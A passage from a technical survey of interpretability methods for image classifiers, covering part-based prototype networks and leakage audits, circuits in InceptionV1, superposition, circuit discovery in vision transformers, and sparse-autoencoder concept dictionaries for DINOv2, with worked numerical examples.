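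Two years later, much of the same team measured how local such part vectors are. Aniraj and colleagues used attributes that belong to a particular part, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the wing. For each discovered part, they trained a linear classifier to predict all the attributes from that part's vector alone. They scored the predictions by mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 if the classifier ranks every photograph with an attribute above every photograph without it. If $K_g^+$ is the set of discovered parts that match the marked part $g$, and $K_g^-$ is the set of all the others, the part specificity of $g$ is

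$$\text{PS}_g=\underset{k\in K_g^+}{\text{average}}\,\text{mAP}_g^k-\underset{k\in K_g^-}{\text{average}}\,\text{mAP}_g^k.$$

If vectors from the head predict head attributes with an mAP of 0.50 and vectors from elsewhere reach 0.47, the part specificity of the head is 0.03.

A low score could have an innocent explanation, since a bird with a black head often has black wings too. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed the part vectors in two ways. Late masking runs the whole photograph through the transformer and then averages the patch features of each part, as PDiscoFormer does. Early masking blocks attention between parts from the first layer on, so each part's vector depends only on its own patches. These are the results for three generations of DINO networks, on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits:

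| Network | CUB, late masking | CUB, early masking | CelebA, late masking | CelebA, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |

For faces, early masking raises part specificity by a factor of 7 to 15. With late masking, the vector of almost any part of the face predicts a smile about as well as the mouth's vector does. The effect on birds is smaller, a factor of 1.6 to 3.7, because even an isolated wing reveals much about the colour of the head. With late masking, SelfPatch was the only one of several networks designed to have more local features that beat all three DINO networks on both datasets. Its scores, 0.047 on CUB and 0.056 on CelebA, were still lower than DINO's with early masking.

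Strictly isolating parts lowers accuracy when attributes are easier to predict from context. Aniraj and colleagues trained a network that discovers parts and then processes them separately. It reached 63.5% mAP on face attributes, compared with 72.0% for a version with late masking. On CUB the loss was only half a point. Adding the scores of both stages gave the best results on every dataset, and the paper presents this as a way to avoid the trade-off between isolation and accuracy. But the first stage's scores can use evidence from outside a part, so the sum doesn't guarantee where the evidence comes from.

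IsoPartFormer also tests the approach on chest X-rays. With late masking, the part with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped the area that radiologists had outlined in 58% of cases. Early masking raised this to 76% in the best version, but a second version with equally strict isolation reached only 56%. Isolation makes a part's evidence local but doesn't ensure that the network picks a sensible part.

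### Encoding each region on its own

Part specificity describes features, and a classifier could in principle ignore whatever has leaked into them. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk and colleagues tested the decisions themselves. Their isolation audit takes the regions that a network's explanation credits and runs each one through the transformer alone, with the class token but without any other patches. The network then combines the results by its usual rule. They also retrained the last layers of each network under these conditions, to see how much accuracy it could recover. The results on CUB were:

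| Network | Full attention | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

Accuracy falls by 33 points for PDiscoFormer and for the network of Zhu and colleagues, by 40 for ProtoPNet and by 48 for ProtoPFormer. ProtoViT loses 82 points, which leaves it close to random guessing. SOP, which already processes groups of patches separately, loses only 5 points.

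The networks were not trained on fragments of birds, so they might fail on isolated regions for that reason alone. In control tests, treating the whole image as one isolated region reproduces the normal accuracy of most of the networks, so for these the procedure itself does not lower accuracy. Accuracy also recovers gradually as the regions are merged. But cutting the image into arbitrary compact chunks lowers accuracy too. The network of Zhu and colleagues scores 64.3% with five chunks, not much more than the 56.5% it scores with its own five regions. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the drop in accuracy as the share of the decision due to leakage.

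The retrained results are therefore more informative than the initial drops, and they differ clearly between networks. ProtoViT can't recover its accuracy, partly because its regions cover just 16% of the image. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger regions and retrained it, it reached 44.8% accuracy. PDiscoFormer ends up less than four points below its original accuracy. On photographs of aircraft and cars, the retrained network is more accurate than the original, though retraining also adjusts layers that the original left frozen. PDiscoFormer as published relies on leakage, but its design apparently doesn't need much of it.

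One result suggests a different kind of failure. With a much larger backbone, the network of Zhu and colleagues classified only 9.3% of a sample of images correctly from the region it labels as foreground, but 90.0% from the background alone. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the larger network takes its evidence from the background. But a network could hardly identify 200 species that well from scenery, so the "background" probably contained most of the bird. Under either interpretation, the foreground label marks the wrong region.

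### Conflation and retained evidence

The audit also includes two measures that only require editing pixels. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that a network credits to region $n$ in the original image. Painting over all the other regions changes it to $e_n^{\text{alone}}$, and painting over only region $n$ changes it to $e_n^{\text{hidden}}$. Then

$$\text{cross-part conflation}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n^{\text{alone}}-e_n|}{\sum_n|e_n|},\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n^{\text{hidden}}|}{\sum_n|e_n|}.$$

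Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Part | Evidence in the original | Other parts painted over | This part painted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Wing | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tail | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Painting over the other parts changes the evidence by 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 out of a total of 10, so the conflation is 30%. Painting over each part itself leaves 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8, so the network keeps 80% of the evidence for parts that are no longer visible.

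For the five part- and prototype-based networks in the audit (all those in the table except SOP), conflation ranged from 8% to 52%, depending on the network and on whether the researchers used a plain colour, a blur or noise. Retained evidence ranged from 62% to 108%, exceeding 100% because painting over a part sometimes raises its evidence.

Neither conflation nor retained evidence is conclusive alone. ProtoViT's conflation is only about 10%, probably because its regions are so small that painting over the others leaves most of the bird visible. Retained evidence could include a constant amount of credit that a network gives any patch, whatever it shows. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of IsoPartFormer with the same parts and scoring rule. With full attention and a plain colour, conflation is 20.4% and retained evidence is 86.0%. With isolated parts, they are 0% and 5.9%,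 so attention must be responsible for nearly all of the difference.

### From six isolated parts to a class score

IsoPartFormer finds the object by clustering DINOv2's patch features, then crops the photograph around it. Without using part labels, it divides the object into six parts by a distance rule similar to PDiscoFormer's, and divides those parts into 16 sub-parts in total. The sub-parts match CUB's marked parts considerably better than 16 parts discovered directly. However, only the six parts contribute to the class score, and they match the marked parts slightly less well than six parts discovered without sub-parts.

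Each part then passes through the transformer alone, with its own copy of the class token, and the average of its patch features becomes the part's vector $f_k$. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the network also runs the patches of two parts through the last four of its 40 layers together, which gives a pair vector $f_{uv}$. Every class $c$ has a learned prototype $P_{ck}$ for each part and $Q_{c,uv}$ for each pair. With $w_k$ for the share of the object that part $k$ covers, $E$ for the number of pairs and $s$ and $s'$ for learned constants, the score is

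$$\text{score}_c=\sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)+\sum_{u<v}\frac{s'}{E}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so a perfect match contributes nothing and every mismatch subtracts from the score. Suppose that a bird has only two parts, that both constants are 20, and that the cosines are as follows:

| Term | Weight | Cosine with cliff swallow | Cosine with barn swallow | Contribution to cliff swallow's lead |
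|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Body | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Head and body together | 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4 |

The cliff swallow scores −0.8 − 2.4 − 2 = −5.2 and the barn swallow −3.2 − 2.4 − 6 = −11.6. The lead of 6.4 points is exactly the sum of the last column, which is what the explanation reports. (The real network compares the winner with the average of the next three classes.)

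A pair term in effect compares a blend of two part vectors with an additional prototype, and doesn't describe how the parts fit together. Before encoding, the network shifts each part to the centre of its own grid, so no term records where the head lies relative to the body, whereas a CompositionalNet's layout would. Tomczyk and colleagues also trained a version in which the two parts of a pair couldn't exchange information, and it was just as accurate on CUB.

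### Accuracy and the price of isolation

IsoPartFormer classifies 91.9% of CUB photographs correctly, against 92.6% for the same network with full attention. Across birds, aircraft and cars, and with two sizes of backbone, isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. This loss is small, since an ordinary classifier with the same backbone reaches 92.1% on CUB.

IsoPartFormer averages 94.3% over 11 datasets, compared with 93.7% for the interpretable network of Zhu and colleagues, which has leakage. The comparison somewhat favors IsoPartFormer because its backbone is about 13 times as large. With a backbone of the same size, it averages 93.0%. IsoPartFormer also needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a single pass through its backbone, mostly to find the object and its parts.

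### Predicting what happens when a part disappears

If an explanation attributes most of the evidence to the head, removing the head should have the largest effect. Tomczyk and colleagues ranked the parts of each bird twice, by claimed contribution and by the effect of removing them. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other networks.

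For IsoPartFormer, this test mostly checks arithmetic. No term depends on parts outside it, so removing the head deletes the terms that contain it and rescales the remaining pairs, and a short formula predicts the effect almost perfectly. The main finding is the low correlations of the other networks, because their explanations list contributions in the same way and readers are likely to assume they mean the same thing.

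The same property lets a reader edit a decision. In one example, replacing a Brewer's blackbird's wing with that of a red-winged blackbird, which has a red shoulder patch, changes the network's answer to red-winged blackbird. In 1,040 such swaps, a simplified version that used only the part terms always gave the answer its explanation implied. With full attention, the explanation implied the right answer in 84% of cases.

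All of this holds only while the division into parts stays fixed, and the network computes that division from the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues let the network find the object and its parts again after each removal, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the background with one from another photograph changed the decision in 21.5% of cases, usually after moving the crop. The shapes of the parts don't seem to carry hidden evidence, since accuracy was 0.7% when every part was painted over and only the outlines were left. The version with full attention still reached 37.5% in that test.

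### A pilot study with 33 people

Each of the 33 participants saw explanations from four methods: IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps for ordinary networks. In one task, they saw four explanations of the same photograph, one for each of four candidate species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. To measure simulatability, the researchers also counted how often the choice matched the network's own answer. In the other task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the network was right. Each task produced 99 answers per method.

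| Method | Picked the true species | Picked the network's answer | Judged correctness (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43 of 99 | 51 of 99 | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40 of 99 | 38 of 99 | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39 of 99 | 46 of 99 | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25 of 99 | 33 of 99 | 50.8% |

IsoPartFormer leads in the first two columns, but by only a few answers over ProtoViT. For picking the true species, only its lead over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant, and PDiscoFormer did no better than chance. On judging correctness, Grad-CAM came first and IsoPartFormer was barely above chance. Faithful explanations apparently do little to help people spot mistakes, perhaps because people would also need to know what the bird's parts should look like.

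The study tested local explanations. A test of global understanding would require people to learn IsoPartFormer's parts and prototypes and then predict its answers to new photographs, which nobody did in this study.

### Learning the prototypes

For CUB, the global explanation would consist of six parts, 1,200 part prototypes and 3,000 pair prototypes. Studying each prototype for one minute would take 70 hours, more than twice as long as for ProtoPNet's. The six parts are easier to learn. They are more consistent across images than those of the other networks in the audit (67.8%, against 63.0% for the runner-up) and much more stable (93.4% against 79.3%).

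The prototypes are harder to interpret. Each is a vector with no stated meaning, and it can only be pictured through the training parts closest to it. On average, 99.2% of the five nearest parts come from the prototype's own species, so the pictures usually show the right bird. But this also makes the prototypes close to single-species detectors, a problem Norrenbrock and colleagues found in some of PIP-Net's prototypes. The pictures for the hooded warbler's head show a black hood, and a reader will assume that the prototype responds to the hood. It could just as well respond to the bill, because isolation separates the head from the wings but doesn't separate the features within the head. Smaller parts would narrow this down with a modest loss of accuracy, which is still 90.9% with 12 parts.

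Tomczyk and colleagues show prototypes for only four of the 200 species, and most of their other examples explain single photographs. They don't compare the prototypes of similar species, so readers can't tell how the model generally distinguishes a common tern from an elegant tern. QPM's feature lists allow this kind of comparison.

The audit has covered only a few networks, all of them transformers. Nobody has run it on the original ProtoPNet with a CNN, ProtoTree, ProtoPool, TesNet, PIP-Net, the QPM family, CompositionalNets or CAVE. Removing patches from the sequence isn't possible in a CNN, but the two pixel-based measures would work on any of these networks whose explanations attribute evidence to image regions. DINO-QPM may be the most interesting candidate, because it derives its 50 features from unchanged DINOv2 patches, and DINOv2 scored poorly on part specificity.

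## How InceptionV1 assembles a car detector from parts

InceptionV1 is an ordinary CNN from 2014, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Nobody designed it to recognise objects by their parts, and its training did not specifically reward it for finding wheels or beaks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) still found part detectors in it. They studied single units (individual filters) and the weights that connect units in neighbouring layers. They call a group of connected units and the weights between them a circuit.

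A unit in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining input from units in the previous layer that detect car windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights also specify where each part should be, so a person can read the rule for combining the parts from the weights.

### Reading where the wheels should be

Like any CNN filter, the car unit computes a weighted sum at each position. Let $a_k(i+\delta)$ be the activation of earlier unit $k$ at an offset $\delta$ from position $i$, $w_k(\delta)$ the weight for that unit and offset, and $b$ a constant. Then

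$$\text{car}(i)=\max\Big(0,\ b+\sum_k\sum_{\delta} w_k(\delta)\,a_k(i+\delta)\Big).$$

The weights from each earlier unit to the car unit form a small grid that a researcher can draw as a picture. The car unit responds to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top.

Here is a version with only two positions, invented weights and $b=0$. Each part detector returns 1 where its part appears and 0 elsewhere.

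| Earlier unit | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom | Place in an upright car | Place in an overturned car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car window | 2 | −1 | Top | Bottom |
| Car body | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | Both |
| Wheel | −1 | 2 | Bottom | Top |

The upright car gives 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 5. The overturned car gives −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. Someone who had read the weights could predict that this unit ignores overturned cars without running the network on a photograph of one. The circuit is therefore a global explanation, but only of one unit. It also resembles the layout in a CompositionalNet, although nobody designed it into InceptionV1.

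The pictures of the weights are slightly simplified. Many of InceptionV1's filters work in two steps, first condensing the previous layer into fewer numbers and then applying a spatial filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together, which ignores the operation between them that sets negative values to zero. The weights also can't rule out leakage, because they show where the wheel unit has to be active but not which pixels, many layers below, made it active.

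A weight between two units can be interpreted only once we know what the units detect. Olah and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds of evidence to work this out. The first is feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make a unit more active. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows what causes the unit to respond. Because these images are extreme and artificial, the researchers also collect ordinary photographs that activate the unit. These show what it responds to in practice and whether it has a second, unrelated trigger. A ProtoPNet prototype comes with only photographic evidence, usually a single photograph.

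Researchers can use the same approach to trace a circuit through several layers. About a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs. One group detects dog heads facing left, and a mirrored group detects those facing right. At each step the two groups inhibit each other, and units for "head with neck" respond only if the head is on the correct side. Later units combine the two groups and respond to a head facing either way. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected dogs from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

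### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

A plausible explanation of a circuit can still be wrong. The most demanding test of such an explanation so far involves curves, which are simpler than cars or dogs. A family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first checked that these units detect curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the units. The images that activated it most were reliably curves, but such strong activations are rare. They therefore also weighted each activation by how often it occurs, and by that measure clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, which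 is plausible because closer analysis revealed faint curves in many images Cammarata had labelled as unrelated.

The best drawn curves activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs, but barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" therefore describes well what such a unit responds to, but it doesn't reliably predict the unit's exact output.

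Each curve unit draws mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an earlier curve detector with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, with positive values along the shape of the curve. The unit therefore checks at each point along the curve whether a small piece of curve runs in the right direction. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Curve units with other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

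If this account is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so by setting all the weights of a small network by hand, using the main ideas they had found in InceptionV1. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial units responded approximately like the originals.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because units built from a badly mistaken account of the algorithm would probably behave differently. But different algorithms can detect curves, so similar responses don't prove that the two networks compute them in the same way. Olah and colleagues also say they don't understand the role of many small weights in the original units. The result covers only one family of units in an early layer, and InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 units. The team had already spent thousands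 of hours studying individual ones.

### A car feature spread over dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than building a better car detector. These units are therefore polysemantic, as is another unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation for this unit produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

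Olah and colleagues explain such units by superposition, in which features share units because there are more features than units. For example, suppose three units mainly detect the heads of spaniels, terriers and huskies, respectively, and a car activates all three at 0.6. In the next layer, a car unit adds the three activations and subtracts 1. A spaniel unit subtracts the terrier and husky activations from the spaniel activation. Both units set negative results to 0.

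| Photograph | Spaniel-head unit | Terrier-head unit | Husky-head unit | Next layer: car | Next layer: spaniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spaniel and terrier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the next layer gets the right answer, so three units have stored four features. In the last row, it misclassifies two dogs side by side as a car and fails to detect the spaniel. The trick works well only if the features that share units rarely occur together, which is usually true of cars and dogs. It also becomes more useful in larger layers, because a layer with $n$ units can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

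This is a serious problem for anyone reading the network one unit at a time. The photographs that activate the first unit most strongly all show spaniels, because cars reach only 0.6, so a reader would call it a spaniel detector. The reader would find no car detector in that layer and might conclude that the network no longer represented cars. The weights also become ambiguous. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

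Norrenbrock and colleagues ran into a similar problem when QPM used the same features for birds and cars. InceptionV1 more likely mixed cars and dogs to save units than because it couldn't tell them apart, since it had already separated them one layer earlier.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes polysemantic units as an obstacle for the original project and reports that sparse autoencoders can split some of them into features with clearer meanings.

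### Circuits for single images

More recent methods search for circuits automatically, often in vision transformers. A layout is harder to read from a transformer's weights because, with self-attention, the influence of one patch on another changes from image to image. These methods instead run the network on chosen images and look for the components that matter. The circuits they find describe those images or, at most, one class, whereas the weights into InceptionV1's car unit apply to every image.

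*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) produces one circuit per image. It uses sparse autoencoders to rewrite each layer's patch vectors as combinations of dictionary features, which replace polysemantic units. Starting from the last layer, it keeps the features that contribute most to the class score, then the features in the previous layer that contribute most to those, and so on.

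To test faithfulness, the researchers measure how much of the class score the circuit preserves by itself. If $m$ is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{whole network})-m(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

If $m$ is 12 for the whole network, 11 for the circuit and 2 for an empty circuit, the faithfulness is 9/10, or 90%. The researchers tested circuits of various sizes on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and combined the results into one score per network. The three networks were an ordinary vision transformer (ViT), DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

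| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Original units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random dictionary features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The large gap between the first two rows is consistent with superposition making single units poor building blocks. The connections within a circuit are less certain than its overall effect on the score. Removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activation of its features in later layers by only a little over half on average.

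These circuits can be easy to follow. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, early features respond to green, middle ones to round shapes, and a late one only to Granny Smiths. Another circuit builds lines from contrasts and curves from lines, much as InceptionV1 does. But the method averages each feature over all patches, so a circuit for a car could include wheels and windows without showing which should be on top.

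One experiment suggests that some of the findings extend beyond a single image. The ViT had learned misleading cues for certain classes, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each of seven classes, the researchers used the circuit from one photograph to identify the misleading feature, then switched that feature off. The network's score for telling photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

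Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, extract several circuits from each image. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17, including separate ones for the sky, the flags and a clock. Each circuit starts from a unit whose activation for this photograph is in the top 1% across all images. The method switches that unit off and finds the units in the next layer whose activation drops sharply. It keeps those that also share with the first unit many of the images that activate them most strongly, then repeats these steps from the units it kept.

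Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by switching off their units in ResNet-50, which lowered the average output score for 100 ImageNet photographs from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66, and switching off units from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. The network depends on the units in these circuits, but this test doesn't show that they are enough to produce the decision.

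The method can also find circuits that several images share, such as a wheel circuit it found in tanks, minibuses and moving vans. In a study, 33 participants rated the circuits' relevance to the image at an average of 3.65 out of 5. The ratings don't show whether the circuits would help anyone predict the network's answers.

### Circuits for whole classes

A circuit for a whole class comes closer to a global explanation. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) find one for each ImageNet class using 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. Each photograph has a copy in which software has erased the object and filled in the background. For each connection between the network's components, the method replaces the original photograph's signal with the copy's. It leaves the connection out of the circuit if this hardly changes the correct class's score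 relative to the others.

Żukowska and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as the network's accuracy on the class when only the circuit's connections carry the original signal. In ViT-B, the smallest of the original vision transformers, accuracy is nearly perfect with fewer than 10% of the connections, or fewer than about 200 of the roughly 2,000 at this level of detail.

That is short enough to read, but the components are whole attention heads and small multi-layer networks, and nobody has established what each of them detects. The circuit therefore shows how information travels through the network, but not what the information is. It also isn't unique. When the researchers repeated the search with other photographs of the same class, the overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was only 0.6 to 0.8. At that level, two circuits of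 100 connections each would share between 75 and 89. Żukowska and colleagues think the network has several partly overlapping routes to the same answer. If so, studying one circuit reveals only one of those routes.

The circuits seem to affect the network's behavior. Writing a misleading word on a photograph can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits that such attacks use and weakened their signals. For large text, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

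Unstable circuits are also the concern of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. They take an existing search method and run it on 1,000 random selections of a class's photographs, leaving out each photograph with probability $p$. A component enters the class's circuit only if the evidence shows that the search would select it in more than a share $\tau$ of such runs. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, its membership then stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ photographs, where

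$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

In the main image experiments, $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95. The fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one photograph. Covering larger changes requires leaving out more photographs each time, which can make the search less reliable. The filter seems to remove the right units. For digital watches, the unstable units responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with a watch, while the stable ones responded to watch faces and dials.

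Anani and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet classes by switching off everything outside a class's circuit and measuring accuracy on photographs of that class. In ResNet-101, the whole network classified 78% correctly, the ordinary circuits 83% and the certified circuits 95%. They present the increase as a strength, but it is a problem if the circuits are meant to explain the network, because the certified circuits must classify at least 17% of the photographs differently from the network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of especially difficult photographs, the network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so the difference is at least 87%.

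The test also uses only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score perfectly on crocodiles. Żukowska and colleagues' accuracy test has the same weakness, though they also report that combined circuits can distinguish two classes. A better test of faithfulness would include photographs of other classes and check whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the network.

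Certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones, but they still keep about a third of the units. The layers that Anani and colleagues searched in ResNet-101 have about 32,500 units, so the circuit for one class has roughly 11,000. At one minute per unit, studying the circuit would take more than 180 hours.

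## How concept dictionaries describe DINOv2 and similar networks

Single units are a poor basis for explaining a network that spreads a concept over several of them, as InceptionV1 did with cars. Concept dictionaries use combinations of units instead. Researchers collect a trained network's activations for many images and rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a fixed list. If the entries have clear meanings, the list could be a large part of a global explanation. But nobody built the network from these entries, so the list may reflect the method that produced it as much as the network.

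### From image segments to sparse autoencoders

ACE, which Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), cuts photographs of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the resulting activations. If one cluster consists mostly of wheels, "wheel" becomes a concept for that class. A segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows half a wheel and half a door. *CRAFT* (2023) removes this restriction with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image patch as a weighted sum of concepts with no negative weights.

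Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also mix concepts, but usually with one large dictionary for all classes and only a few active entries per patch. One formula covers all three methods:

$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A-ZD\rVert^2,\qquad Z\ge 0.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation vector of one patch or segment, each row of $D$ is a dictionary entry, and each row of $Z$ lists how much of every entry the patch or segment contains. A row of $Z$ has a single 1 in ACE and at most about $k$ nonzero amounts in an SAE. $D$ is global because it is the same for every image, while the amounts in $Z$ are local.

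In this invented example, each patch feature has only two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: fur (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and ear (0.6, 0.8). The patch feature (2.6, 0.8) equals both 2 × fur + 1 × ear and 2.6 × fur + 0.8 × grass. Both descriptions use two entries. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the amounts, which favours the first description (3 against 3.4), but the patch feature alone does not determine which description is right.

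An SAE's encoder computes the amounts in one pass instead of searching for the best ones. It multiplies the patch feature by learned weights, sets negative results to zero and, in many versions, keeps only the $k$ largest. Suppose the encoder only measured how well the patch feature matches each entry. It would get 2.6 for fur, 0.8 for grass and 2.2 for ear. Keeping the top two would rebuild the feature as (3.92, 1.76), which is far too large, because fur and ear overlap and the encoder counts the shared part twice. Training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

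If the classifier is linear, the dictionary also gives a rule for combining concepts into a class score. For a class with weights (2, 1), the patch feature contributes 2 × 2.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 6 to the score. Applying the same weights to the dictionary entries gives 2 for fur, 1 for grass and 2 for ear. The first description, with 2 of fur and 1 of ear, gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. The second, with 2.6 of fur and 0.8 of grass, gives 2.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 6. Both descriptions therefore give the correct score, but part of it comes from ear in the first and from grass in the second.

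### 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to build a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2 from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. This version of DINOv2 computes 261 vectors per image: 256 patch features, the class token and four registers, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. The SAE approximates each 768-number vector by combining about eight dictionary entries. These approximations account for more than 88% of the variance in the vectors, but that doesn't establish how often a classifier would give the same answer from them as from the originals.

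Reading the dictionary's 32,000 entries at one minute each would take 533 hours, and a linear classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would add 32 million weights. Fel and colleagues instead rank the entries for each class by multiplying each entry's average activation by its weight, then study the highest-ranked.

For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three entries include one that is active almost everywhere except on the animal. This entry disappears when the researchers mask the animal, so it isn't simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not at that location. The masking experiment also supports a simpler explanation. DINOv2's patches exchange information, so patches of grass may just encode the presence of a rabbit nearby. Under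 either interpretation, this is an unusually clear case of leakage, and a heat map of the entry would highlight the grass, leading a person to conclude wrongly that the classifier relies on the background.

Classification uses a wider range of entries than outlining objects or estimating distance, the other two tasks the researchers tested. The 50 most important entries for outlining objects all follow contours, such as the edges of limbs or towers. To study distance estimation, the researchers removed particular cues from photographs and recorded which entries reacted. Many entries fell into three groups, which respond to converging lines, shadows and changes in texture. Hundreds of other entries are active only on the registers and seem to describe the whole image, including its lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

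### Concepts that aren't separate

An SAE assumes that a patch feature is a sum of a few nearly independent directions. Fel and colleagues started from that assumption and found several patterns that fit it poorly. Three dictionary entries are active throughout the dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Some entries point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, so they are two ends of one scale. Entries that matter for the same task also resemble each other more than randomly chosen ones do. The patch features of a single photograph form a smooth, connected surface, even after the researchers remove position information.

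They propose that DINOv2 builds each vector from landmarks, which they call archetypes. A patch might be mostly rabbit among the animals, mostly brown among the colours and mostly fluffy among the textures. With $a_{gj}$ for archetype $j$ in group $g$, and only a few groups active at once, the vector is

$$x=\sum_{g}\sum_j z_{gj}\,a_{gj},\qquad z_{gj}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j z_{gj}=1\ \text{ for each active group } g.$$

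Attention already does something like this, since each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a location in feature space rather than a direction. A patch's feature can be moved towards the "rabbit" landmark until it reaches it, but moving it further in the same direction takes it to where no real patch feature would be.

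The evidence is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues stress. Their most striking result is that ten archetypes per image can reconstruct the patch features at least as well as the SAE. But this method chooses new archetypes for every image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Because the archetypes change from image to image, they would also provide only a local explanation.

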